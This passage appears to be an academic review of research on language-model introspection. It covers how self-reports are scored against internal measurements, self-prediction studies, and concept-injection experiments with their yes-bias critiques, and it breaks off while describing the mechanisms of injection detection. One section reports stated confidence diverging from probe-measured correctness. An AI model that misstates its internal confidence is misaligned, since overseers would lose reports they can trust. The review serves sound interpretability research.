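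Correlation also depends on how widely the cases vary. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters for how fast people can breathe out. For all 17 people, r was 0.94. It was 0.88 for those below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above, although it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than overall. Martorell and Bianchi chose some of their topics to produce particular moods, which widened the range and made a relation easier to detect, but r would probably be lower in ordinary conversations. If a model answers 7 almost every time, there is hardly any variation in its reports to correlate with the measurement.

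Noise in either measure usually pulls r towards zero. If the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't noise, then:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measurement × reliability of report)

With reliabilities of 0.8 for the probe and 0.5 for the rating, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.38, and even a perfect one would appear as 0.63. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the estimates often vary widely. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* describes a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, in which the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. A weak correlation between noisy measures is therefore poor evidence that the underlying relation is weak.

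The formula assumes that the two sources of noise are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that related noise can inflate r instead. This is a risk when researchers read the probe at the token where the model chooses its digit. Reporting only the best of many layers also inflates r.

### What inflates exact prediction

Base rates are the most common problem with exact-match rates. In the label example, a model that always output 0 would match on 95% of trials. A model that output 1 on a random 5% of trials would match on 90.5% of all trials on average (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), slightly more often than the model in the example. An exact-match rate should therefore be reported with the share of the most common label.

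Having few categories also makes the test easier to pass by guessing. A guesser gets ten answers in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts with two equally common labels, and once in ten billion with ten. The studies that Singh and colleagues re-examined sorted numbers computed from activations into two or three groups. Such labels solve the units problem but discard most of the detail. If a model only has to report whether a quantity is high or low, it can succeed by following the general trend, which makes the test much like a correlation test.

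A model can also predict the quantity from cues in the prompt, which can be hard to notice. For example, an insult is such a cue if the quantity tends to be high whenever the prompt contains one. An input-only baseline tests for this by using a predictor that is given the prompt but none of the model's later processing. An exact-match rate of 80% is unimpressive if the baseline gets 79%, even when guessing would get 50%. The same baseline is useful in correlation tests, where a cue in the prompt is another common cause of the self-report and the measured quantity.

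### Matching a probability and being calibrated

Research on confidence often tests calibration instead, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. About 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model gives each of its answers an internal probability of 0.60, states 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but overstates its internal probability every time. If it had stated 60%, it would have reported that probability correctly but been badly underconfident about its answers.

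Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that the uncertainty a model expresses should match its internal state, which they call faithful uncertainty. A model may be unable to detect which of its beliefs are false, but it could still report how likely it is to give the same answer again. They also point out that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. A model that states 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

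*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence in its forecasts with a probe trained to detect correct answers. Given one correct and one incorrect forecast, the probe scored the correct one higher 75.6% of the time, and stated confidence 75.8%. Yet when stated confidence was 93%, the model was right only 70% of the time, and the average calibration error of stated confidence was about twice the probe's (0.093 against 0.044). Both measures were compared with outcomes rather than with each other, so these results don't establish that the model had a better estimate internally and misreported it. The two could rank forecasts equally well while disagreeing about many individual ones, and the probe had the advantage of being trained on which answers were right.

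### Which test to use

Which test to use depends on what the self-report is for. Suppose a company wants a person to check every answer whose internal probability is below 0.80. In the quiz example, the first two answers fall below that threshold, but all the model's reports are above 0.90, so a company relying on the reports would check none of them. This use requires the report to replace the measurement, and only an exact prediction test can show whether it can. Bland and Altman recommend deciding beforehand how large an error would be acceptable. Their two meters had an r of 0.94 but could differ by almost 80 litres per minute in either direction, which is too much for treating patients.

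If the company can check only the least certain quarter of answers, the same reports work perfectly, because only their order matters. Correlation is also the right test for monitoring a trend, such as whether a model's distress score rises during long conversations. For most states without a unit, it is the only test available. But the correlation has to be measured over the same kind of variation that is being monitored, because a strong correlation across conversations doesn't show that ratings follow the score from turn to turn within one conversation.

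Even an r of 1 with no prediction errors would not establish grounding or privileged access. Before a model writes anything, its activations depend only on its fixed weights and the prompt. A separate program could in principle learn to predict them from the prompt, and a model could have learned the same mapping without using those activations.

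## Studies that ask models to predict their own values

An exact prediction test needs a question about the model with a checkable answer. Researchers have asked models what they are about to write, what probability they assign to a piece of text, and which label a measurement of their activations produced. Some of these studies score the answers by correlation rather than exact match.

### The model's own output

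*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) introduced a design that later researchers have both copied and criticized. The researchers give a model a prompt such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and record its answer, say Togo. In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second letter of its answer to that prompt would be. The right reply is "o". They also ask whether the model would continue a series with an even number, or pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They ask for a property of the answer because, if asked for the answer itself, the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just respond to the prompt. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

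Models were poor at this at first. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 32.6% right and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 26.4%, roughly what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 30,000 such questions with the right answers. On six datasets left out of the training, accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o and 48.5% for Llama.

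The examples might only have taught each model some facts about its typical behaviour. Another model could learn those facts too, so Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama and Llama to predict GPT-4o. Although GPT-4o was the more capable model, it predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy, compared with Llama's 48.5% for itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

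Memorized facts are even less likely to explain two further results. First, the models became better at predicting how their answers would vary, although the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" with a probability of 70%. On animal questions, the mean absolute deviation between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour only reached 21.3. Second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and its predictions partly shifted to match. Where its old and new behaviour differed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the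 old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it on questions about the change.

### Simulating an answer

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models succeed by self-simulation. Asked what the second letter of its response to the hypothetical prompt "Near the summits of Mount" would be, a model might compute the continuation "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the "u" in later layers. Another model might compute "Everest" the same way and answer "v". Each model would then predict itself better than it predicted the other, however much training data they shared.

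This gives a model privileged access but requires no second-order representation. The test also can't distinguish a model that is answering about itself from one that ignores the word "your" in the question. Asking the same model what another system would write would help. If it gave its own answer there too, its answer would not depend on whom the question was about.

The failures fit this explanation. A model that has to reply at once can't work through a long answer word by word. Even after training, GPT-4o predicted the third word of its output no better than if it had always guessed the most common answer, and the models struggled to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. If simulation is the mechanism, models that can do more computation in a single run should be able to predict further ahead. Perez and Long had hoped that practice on checkable questions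 would teach a general habit of self-examination. The training taught these models something much narrower, and it brought no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, turn this kind of task into a definition of introspection. The π stands for a model's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. They write it π(a|s), where s is the text so far and a is the next token. For any function f, a model is "f-introspective" if it can directly and accurately compute:

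f(π(a|s), s)

If f picks out the second word of the model's answer to s, the model must state that word without first writing the answer. Naphade and colleagues forbid written reasoning to prevent self-simulation, but this only prevents the model from simulating itself in writing. Simulation inside the network is one way of computing f, so under their definition it counts as introspection rather than as a rival explanation.

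The benchmark's word-prediction task uses 200 creative-writing prompts. The model has to name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give at a temperature of 0, and the word must match exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Ten models' accuracies range from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The same list has an entry called "Self Introspection" at 54.55%, below six of the ten models, so the list may not rank how well each model predicts itself. The comparison between models is easier to interpret. Averaged over all the tasks in the benchmark, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, without any fine-tuning. Chance alone would produce such a difference about 2% of the time.

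However, a model can pass the first-word version by beginning to answer the prompt and stopping after one word, which Binder and colleagues took care to avoid. The same problem affects another of Naphade and colleagues' experiments, in which they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. The model then improved at answering questions like "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in its training. They conclude that ordinary training can teach introspection by accident. But they had restricted the model's output to the 50 possible labels, so it only had to produce the label it had learned for that question.

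A task about ethical dilemmas is more demanding, because the immediate answer isn't the right one. The model first reasons at length and gives a probability for each of two actions. In separate runs, it has to predict those probabilities without reasoning, or simply give its immediate view. Naphade and colleagues measure how far each of these is from the considered answer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

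divergence = sum of p × log₂(p / q)

Here p stands for the considered probabilities and q for the predicted or immediate ones. Suppose the model's immediate answer gives one action 95%, it predicts that its considered answer will give 80%, and the considered answer gives 70%. The divergence is 0.47 bits for the immediate answer and 0.04 bits for the prediction, so the model has anticipated most of the change. In GPT-5.2, predictions were on average much closer than immediate answers, so the model was not just reporting its first reaction. It could still have relied on general knowledge, since anyone who expects reflection to make people less certain would also lower 95% towards 80%.

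### The model's own probabilities

Words and letters are either right or wrong, whereas a probability allows a model to be slightly off. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models' answers about grammar agree with the probabilities they give to sentences. They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences:

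direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the stated preference, they asked the model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers, and took the difference between the log probabilities of these answers. They asked again with the sentences in the opposite order and averaged the results, which removes any general bias towards "1". (Some of their prompts asked about one sentence at a time.)

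For example, if sentence 1 is e³, or about 20, times as probable as sentence 2, the direct preference is 3. If the model is asked to choose and gives sentence 1 a probability of 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the stated preference is the average of log(0.8/0.2) and log(0.6/0.4), which is about 0.90. Song, Mahowald and Hu calculated Pearson's r between the two preferences across 294 pairs of sentences, after leaving out those on which nearly all models agreed. This is a correlation test, so the two preferences aren't expected to be equal, even though both come from probabilities.

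The models judged grammar well by either method, but the two methods often gave different answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. A model's stated preferences might still match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder and colleagues' comparison could give this result without any introspection, because a model is always more similar to itself than to another model. They therefore compared every model's stated preferences with every model's probabilities, and checked whether models predicted themselves better than similarity would explain.

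The first experiment gave no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of closely related models, such as one that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training. Prediction was significantly worse only with unrelated models. A second experiment, which asked models which of two words better continued a text, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

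The control may be too strict to detect a weak form of access. If two models' direct preferences correlate at 0.95, and one model's stated preferences correlate with its own direct ones at 0.30, we would expect its stated preferences to correlate with the other model's direct ones at about 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. (This assumes that the stated preferences are related to the other model's preferences only through the model's own.) A gap of 0.015 is hard to detect in 294 pairs, although the 21 models provide many comparisons. The questions were also about English rather than about the model. A model with access to its own probabilities could give an ungrammatical sentence a high probability and still correctly answer that the other sentence is better English. The results are therefore good evidence against using such questions to find out a model's probabilities, but weaker evidence that models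 couldn't report those probabilities if asked. Binder and colleagues' models had also done badly before fine-tuning, so the two studies don't conflict on what models can do without such fine-tuning.

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in translation. Two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, translated from English into five languages. Each model was then asked for its confidence in every word or token, either as a number from 0 to 1 or as a phrase such as "fairly certain". Numerical ratings of whole words agreed most closely with the token probabilities, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama. For numerical ratings of tokens, the correlations were lower, at −0.07 and 0.08.

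The models gave only multiples of 0.1, so they could not have reported a probability such as 0.67 exactly. Rounding doesn't explain the low correlations, though. Marashian and colleagues use the shortcut formula for Spearman's coefficient, which tends to overstate weak correlations when there are many ties.

Stated confidence and token probability disagree partly because they measure different things. If two synonyms would both be correct, the model may give each a probability of about 50% and still state high confidence that the one it chose is right. Stated confidence was about as good as token probability at identifying the words that human annotators had marked as errors, though neither was very good. The procedure also made introspection difficult. Marashian and colleagues asked about confidence in a separate conversation, so the model could not use attention to retrieve activations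 from when it produced the translation. They also did not tell the model that the translation was its own, so it had no particular reason to draw on its own probabilities.

### Labels computed from activations

With words and probabilities, the model at least produces the thing it has to predict. A number that a researcher computes from activations never appears in the model's output, and the model has no name for it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, deal with this by teaching the label through examples, much as neurofeedback shows people a score calculated from their brain activity. Their reporting task works as follows:

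1. They take sentences in which someone describes doing something morally acceptable or unacceptable, and run the model on each one.
2. At a chosen layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of the sentence, which gives one activation per sentence.
3. They choose a direction. One option is the direction that best separates acceptable from unacceptable actions, which they find with logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probe. Another is a principal component. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.
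4. They take the dot product of each activation with this direction.
5. They split the scores at the median. Scores of −0.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0 have a median of 0.75, so the labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1.
6. They show the model a series of sentences with their labels, written as if the model had said them. The instructions describe the label as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence".
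7. They add a new sentence and compare the logits of "0" and "1" for its label. The token with the higher logit is the model's report.

The score is the share of labels that the model gets right, so this is an exact prediction test. Because the labels are split at the median, guessing would score about 50%. The models did better than that and improved with more examples. They learned the moral direction fastest and did better on early principal components than on later ones, but they scored far below what a classifier with full access to the activations could. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, mainly directions that have a clear meaning or along which activations vary a lot.

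The same pattern would appear if the models were inferring the labels from the meaning of the sentences. After seeing a few kind acts labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0, anyone could guess the next label without knowing anything about activations. A direction with a clear meaning would be the easiest to learn this way.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the probe. The probe then defines a direction unrelated to whether an action is acceptable. Each activation still has a score along that direction, so a model with access to its own activations could in principle learn the resulting labels. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

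An arbitrary direction might also be hard to learn because the model saw too few examples. It saw fewer than 500, while an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so many different directions fit the labels equally well. Even an observer with full access to the activations could have picked the wrong one. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with enough examples, using a version of Qwen 2.5 that accepts a much longer prompt. Accuracy on the shuffled labels was still low. However, the shuffled direction might capture little of the variation between sentences, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found such directions hard to report.

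For the principal components, Singh and colleagues compared the models with an input-only baseline, a classifier that gets the average of the starting vectors of a sentence's tokens, before any layer has processed them. It can use the choice of words, but not their order or how one word changes the meaning of another. Although the labels came from deep inside the network, this classifier predicted those for the first principal component at least as well as the models did, given the same number of labelled examples. Results for the other components were similar.

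This means that the models' accuracy is no evidence of privileged access, though it doesn't prove that they used the words rather than their activations. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task could satisfy the condition. Its labels would have to depend on something that the text doesn't reveal. Aoki and colleagues make the same criticism of Ji-An and colleagues' tests of whether models can control their activations, and they aim for such labels in their own version of the neurofeedback experiment.

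### Competing beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) derive their label from a measure called belief dominance. They give a model a prompt that contradicts what it has learned, then ask it about the contradicted fact. For example, the prompt says that the artist George Auriol worked in London, while the model has learned that he worked in Paris, and the question is where he worked. Belief dominance estimates how strongly each of the two answers is present in the model's activations while it responds.

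To calculate it, they save the activation at every layer for every token of the response. They insert each one into a separate run of the model, in place of the x in "Sure, I will tell you about x", and check whether the model goes on to mention Paris. Belief dominance is the share of saved activations for which it does:

belief dominance of "Paris" = (number of activations that lead to "Paris") / (number of layers × number of tokens)

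Belief dominance is the fraction of a model's activations that lead to a given answer. For example, if a model with 32 layers writes three tokens, there are 96 activations, and if 24 of them lead to "Paris", the belief dominance of "Paris" is 0.25. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sort these values into three groups, show the model 30 labelled examples, and ask it to assign new cases to a group. They report that models often did this with accuracy well above chance, and take this as a sign that models have some access to their internal states.

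Singh and colleagues again looked for a shortcut by training classifiers on the starting vectors of just two names. One version received the subject and the answer in the prompt (George Auriol and London), and the other received the two competing answers (Paris and London). Neither received the rest of the prompt or any sign that it contained a false claim. The table gives their accuracy at predicting the dominance of the learned answer and of the answer in the prompt. Picking one of the three groups at random would score 0.33.

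| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier with subject and prompt's answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier with both answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every case. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers pick up on how common a name is, because models recall facts about well-known people and places more easily. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the classifiers learned from 450 cases and the models from 30 examples, though a model has already learned from its training data which names are common. The names alone contain enough information to reach the models' accuracy, so the models need not have consulted their beliefs.

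### Decision weights that no one could guess

One way to prevent such shortcuts is to make the internal quantity random. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each. Each weight sets how much a feature counts for or against an option. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A flat that scores 0.9 and 0.8 on these features gets 54 − 32 = 22 points. One that scores 0.6 and 0.2 gets 36 − 8 = 28, so Macbeth prefers the smaller flat with the lower ceiling.

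They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights. They then gave the models new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind their decisions. These learned weights correlated with the original random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models had to state how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a character.

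The reports were scored by their correlation with the learned weights, not by exact match. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, so a best-fitting straight line based on the reports would account for 29% and 25% of the variance in the learned weights. When the original models, which had not seen the choices, answered the same questions, their reports hardly correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01). The fine-tuned models were therefore not relying on common sense about what people look for in a flat. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from choices earlier in the conversation, because there were none.

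Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to 0.80, the highest the researchers know of for people reporting their own decision weights.

These results don't show how the models arrive at their reports. The training on choices may have separately taught a model to choose small flats for Macbeth and to say that Macbeth dislikes floor space. This would be a case of the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett, two of the study's authors, warn about. The report would then be stored knowledge about a preference, retrieved like any other fact. The study did not test whether the models introspect, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Singh and colleagues add that weights of this kind are stable traits, so even an accurate report needn't reflect what the model is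 computing during a particular decision.

The simplest version of this objection is less convincing because, after training on reports, the models also became better at reporting weights that nobody had given them, for new characters and new kinds of decision. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The models had not been fine-tuned on these characters' choices, so such fine-tuning could not have given them ready-made descriptions. But these weights, unlike the earlier ones, were not random. The models decided which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, for example, from their general idea of what such a person would like, and another model could have guessed much of that. A comparison with another model's predictions would have been more informative here than anywhere else in the study, but Plunkett and colleagues compare the models only with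 themselves before the training.

### Who plays the outsider

The experiments on models differ in whether they include an outsider, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 study of people's self-explanations, and in how much that outsider knows:

| Study | Score | Outsider | Did the model do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Exact match | Another model trained on the same examples | Yes, by 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
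| Naphade and colleagues | Exact match for words; other measures for other tasks | Other models, with no special training | Yes, on average |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Correlation | Other models, including near-copies | Not beyond the effect of similarity |
| Marashian and colleagues | Correlation | None | Not tested |
| Ji-An and colleagues | Exact match | None; Singh and colleagues added a classifier that sees only word vectors | No |
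| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Exact match | None; Singh and colleagues added a classifier that sees only two names | No |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Correlation | The same model before fine-tuning | Yes, for the random weights |

Nisbett and Wilson's observers lived in the same society as the people they judged and shared their ideas about why people do things. A near-copy of a model is the closest equivalent, and only Song, Mahowald and Hu included one. Naphade and colleagues found an advantage without training and Song, Mahowald and Hu did not, but the two studies used different tasks and different outsiders, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Running the word-prediction task on near-copies would help settle this.

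The outsider in Plunkett and colleagues' study is a weak comparison because it never had a chance to learn the new weights, although it does show that the reports depend on the fine-tuning. Someone who knew the random weights used to generate the choices could have predicted the learned weights with a correlation of 0.84 or 0.87, which is better than the models' own reports, even after training. Someone with only the 50 training choices for each character could also have estimated the weights, though less precisely. A self-report would be more useful where developers don't know which preferences the training data contain, if it is also accurate there.

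An outsider can also predict the model too well for the comparison to be informative. A near-copy that gives almost the same answers as the model will predict it well just by simulating itself. The most useful prompts are therefore those on which two near-copies give different answers. General knowledge and shared training would lead both to the same guess, so a model that still predicted its own answer would have to use something particular to itself, though silently simulating the answer would be enough.

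## Experiments that change the internal state

An accurate self-report can come from a cue in the prompt, from a common cause of the report and the measured state, or from facts the model learned about itself in training. These explanations remain possible however closely the report agrees with the measurement, but changing the internal state excludes most of them.

Suppose a researcher uses the same prompt on every trial but tosses a coin first. On heads, the researcher draws one of 50 concepts at random and adds its vector to the residual stream. Topic and tone are the same on heads and tails, so if the model's answers differ, the added vector must have caused the difference. The experiment can therefore test grounding. Someone who reads only the prompt will guess the coin correctly half the time and the concept once in 50 tries, so the researcher doesn't need to train an input-only baseline.

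The researcher knows only which vector they added. A vector computed from text about bread may give the model something like a thought about bread, or it may mainly disrupt the model's processing, and the model could answer "yes" in either case. Most disagreement about these experiments is over which happens.

### Concept injection

The best-known experiment of this kind is the one in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey's procedure has five steps:

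1. Run the model on a prompt that involves a concept and on a comparison prompt that doesn't. Record the activations at the last token before each reply and subtract one from the other to get the concept's vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
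4. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. Start at the line break before the words "Trial 1" and continue while the model writes its answer.
5. Count a success if the model claims to detect a thought and then names the right concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and other Claude models less often. None of the models in public use claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. A model that falsely claims a detection 3% of the time would make no errors in 100 trials about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably below 3% but may not be zero.

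When Lindsey injected the vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in its first words and connected it with loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred the injection, so the report meets the internality condition. It also called the thought "overly intense", but nobody can check that detail, and the model may have made it up. Lindsey warns that models still fail most of the time and that injection puts them in a situation unlike any in their training or normal use.

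### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models and scored detection and naming separately. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed a detection on 3.6% to 53.9% of injection trials but named the right concept on only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B claimed a detection on 4.3% to 31.7% and named the right concept on 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model claimed a detection on a control trial, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50. The detection rates leave out garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often cause.

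Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect near misses, such as "lakes" for "oceans". Instead, the guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, whatever the researchers had injected. With no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word.

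Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The researchers think correct guesses occur because the injected vector makes the model more likely to write the concept's word. The timing of Qwen's guesses fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer, as if the vector needed time to displace the default guess. When the researchers instead stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less if the injection was in the middle or late layers.

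For injections in earlier layers, stopping the injection before the answer made no significant difference to how often the model named the right concept. The vector can't have been pushing the model towards the word during the answer, so some information about the concept must have survived in the activations from the prompt. Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the same in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, and the model detected the injection 0.3% of the time. When they added accurate information to the prompt about how introspection works in AI models, detection rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

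Kulveit and colleagues also measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. The answers carried 0.61 bits of information with the original prompt and 1.05 bits with the added explanation. Always naming the right concept would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and guessing would give none. Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't distinguish recognizing an injected thought from finding the word more probable. The concept may still influence the answer even if the model doesn't represent it as injected.

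### A bias towards "yes"

Injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly "no", and the injections did not produce more "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* points out that this check can miss a bias. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" depends on the difference between their logits:

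p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

Suppose an injection adds 4 to *d* for every question. If *d* for "Is the Earth flat?" started at −10, it would rise to −6. The probability of "yes" would rise from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model would still answer "no". If *d* for the detection question started at −3, it would rise to 1, and the probability of "yes" would rise from 5% to 73%. A general bias toward "yes" would therefore look like a strong ability to detect injections.

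The post therefore compares shifts in *d* rather than rates of "yes", using 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths in each of 14 open models. On average, injection shifted *d* towards "yes" by only 0.013 logits more on the detection question than on the factual questions (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16).

Individual models differ widely from this average. The detection question moved further towards "yes" than the factual questions did in Qwen 1.7B (by 4.14 logits) and Llama 3B (3.27), and less far in OLMo 7B (by 2.79) and Qwen 32B (2.83). Because these differences are so large, we can't infer much about open models in general from the narrow interval. If each model counts as one observation, these four values alone imply an interval of at least one logit on either side of the average. The models show no consistent effect specific to the detection question, but a few of them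 may have one.

The post explains this by saying that injection makes models less certain, which moves *d* towards zero and so shifts a confident "no" towards "yes". If that is right, a confident "yes" should shift towards "no". To test this, the experimenter reversed the questions, asking for example whether the Earth is round. Several models moved towards "no", but others didn't. Across individual questions, the starting value of *d* predicted the shift fairly well.

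Lederman and Mahowald also found some bias of this kind, using questions closer in form to the original. At one setting, injections led Qwen to answer "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. However, at the layers where those two rates differed clearly, the question about its own injected thoughts got more "yes" answers than any of the control questions. A bias towards "yes" therefore explains much but not all of Qwen's apparent detection.

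*Introspection or entropy?* also runs a mismatch test, which injects one concept, such as masquerades, and asks whether the model detects a thought about another, such as oceans. None of the 14 models leaned significantly more towards "yes" when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that their answers did not depend on which concept was injected, but weaker evidence that they could not detect the injection, since a model that detected a disturbance without identifying its content would also answer the same way in both cases. A commenter who had worked on *Latent Introspection* objected that the injection was still active while the models answered, which adds noise.

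### Unusual states that come from the prompt

A model that can detect a disturbance may still be unable to tell that someone has changed its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual only on the trials where it was altered, so the correct answers are the same whether the model is detecting an unusual state or an altered one. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials where they injected nothing and instead pushed the model towards a concept with text at the start of the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X".

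When the only options were an injected thought or no disturbance, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of moderate detection with very few false positives. But they also often classified the trials with obsessive prompts as injections. This mistake is partly excusable, because these prompts do change what the model is inclined to talk about, and neither option describes that. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation through the text. Even then, Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and also failed with three.

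The models don't report an injection after every oddity. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model's first reply in the conversation was a stray word such as "Bread." instead of "Ok." Without an injection, neither of their models then claimed to detect anything. This may differ from Singh and colleagues' result because Lederman and Mahowald's models were larger, or because a stray word probably disturbs processing less than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

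Singh and colleagues' result doesn't rule out self-monitoring. A person can know that they keep thinking about bread without knowing whether a smell or a conversation started it, and a model might likewise represent its own state but not the cause. Singh and colleagues accept this point but conclude that these reports give no evidence of sensitivity to changes in activations in particular, rather than to anything unusual.

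### How one model detects injections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the steps inside a network between the injection of a concept and the model's answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model detected about 39% of these injections at their main setting.

To make the later layers easier to interpret, they used transcoders, which are trained approximations that break up part of a layer's computation into many separate features. Two kinds of feature turned out to matter:

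- Gates, which are in layers 45 to 61, push the model towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection.
- Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite.

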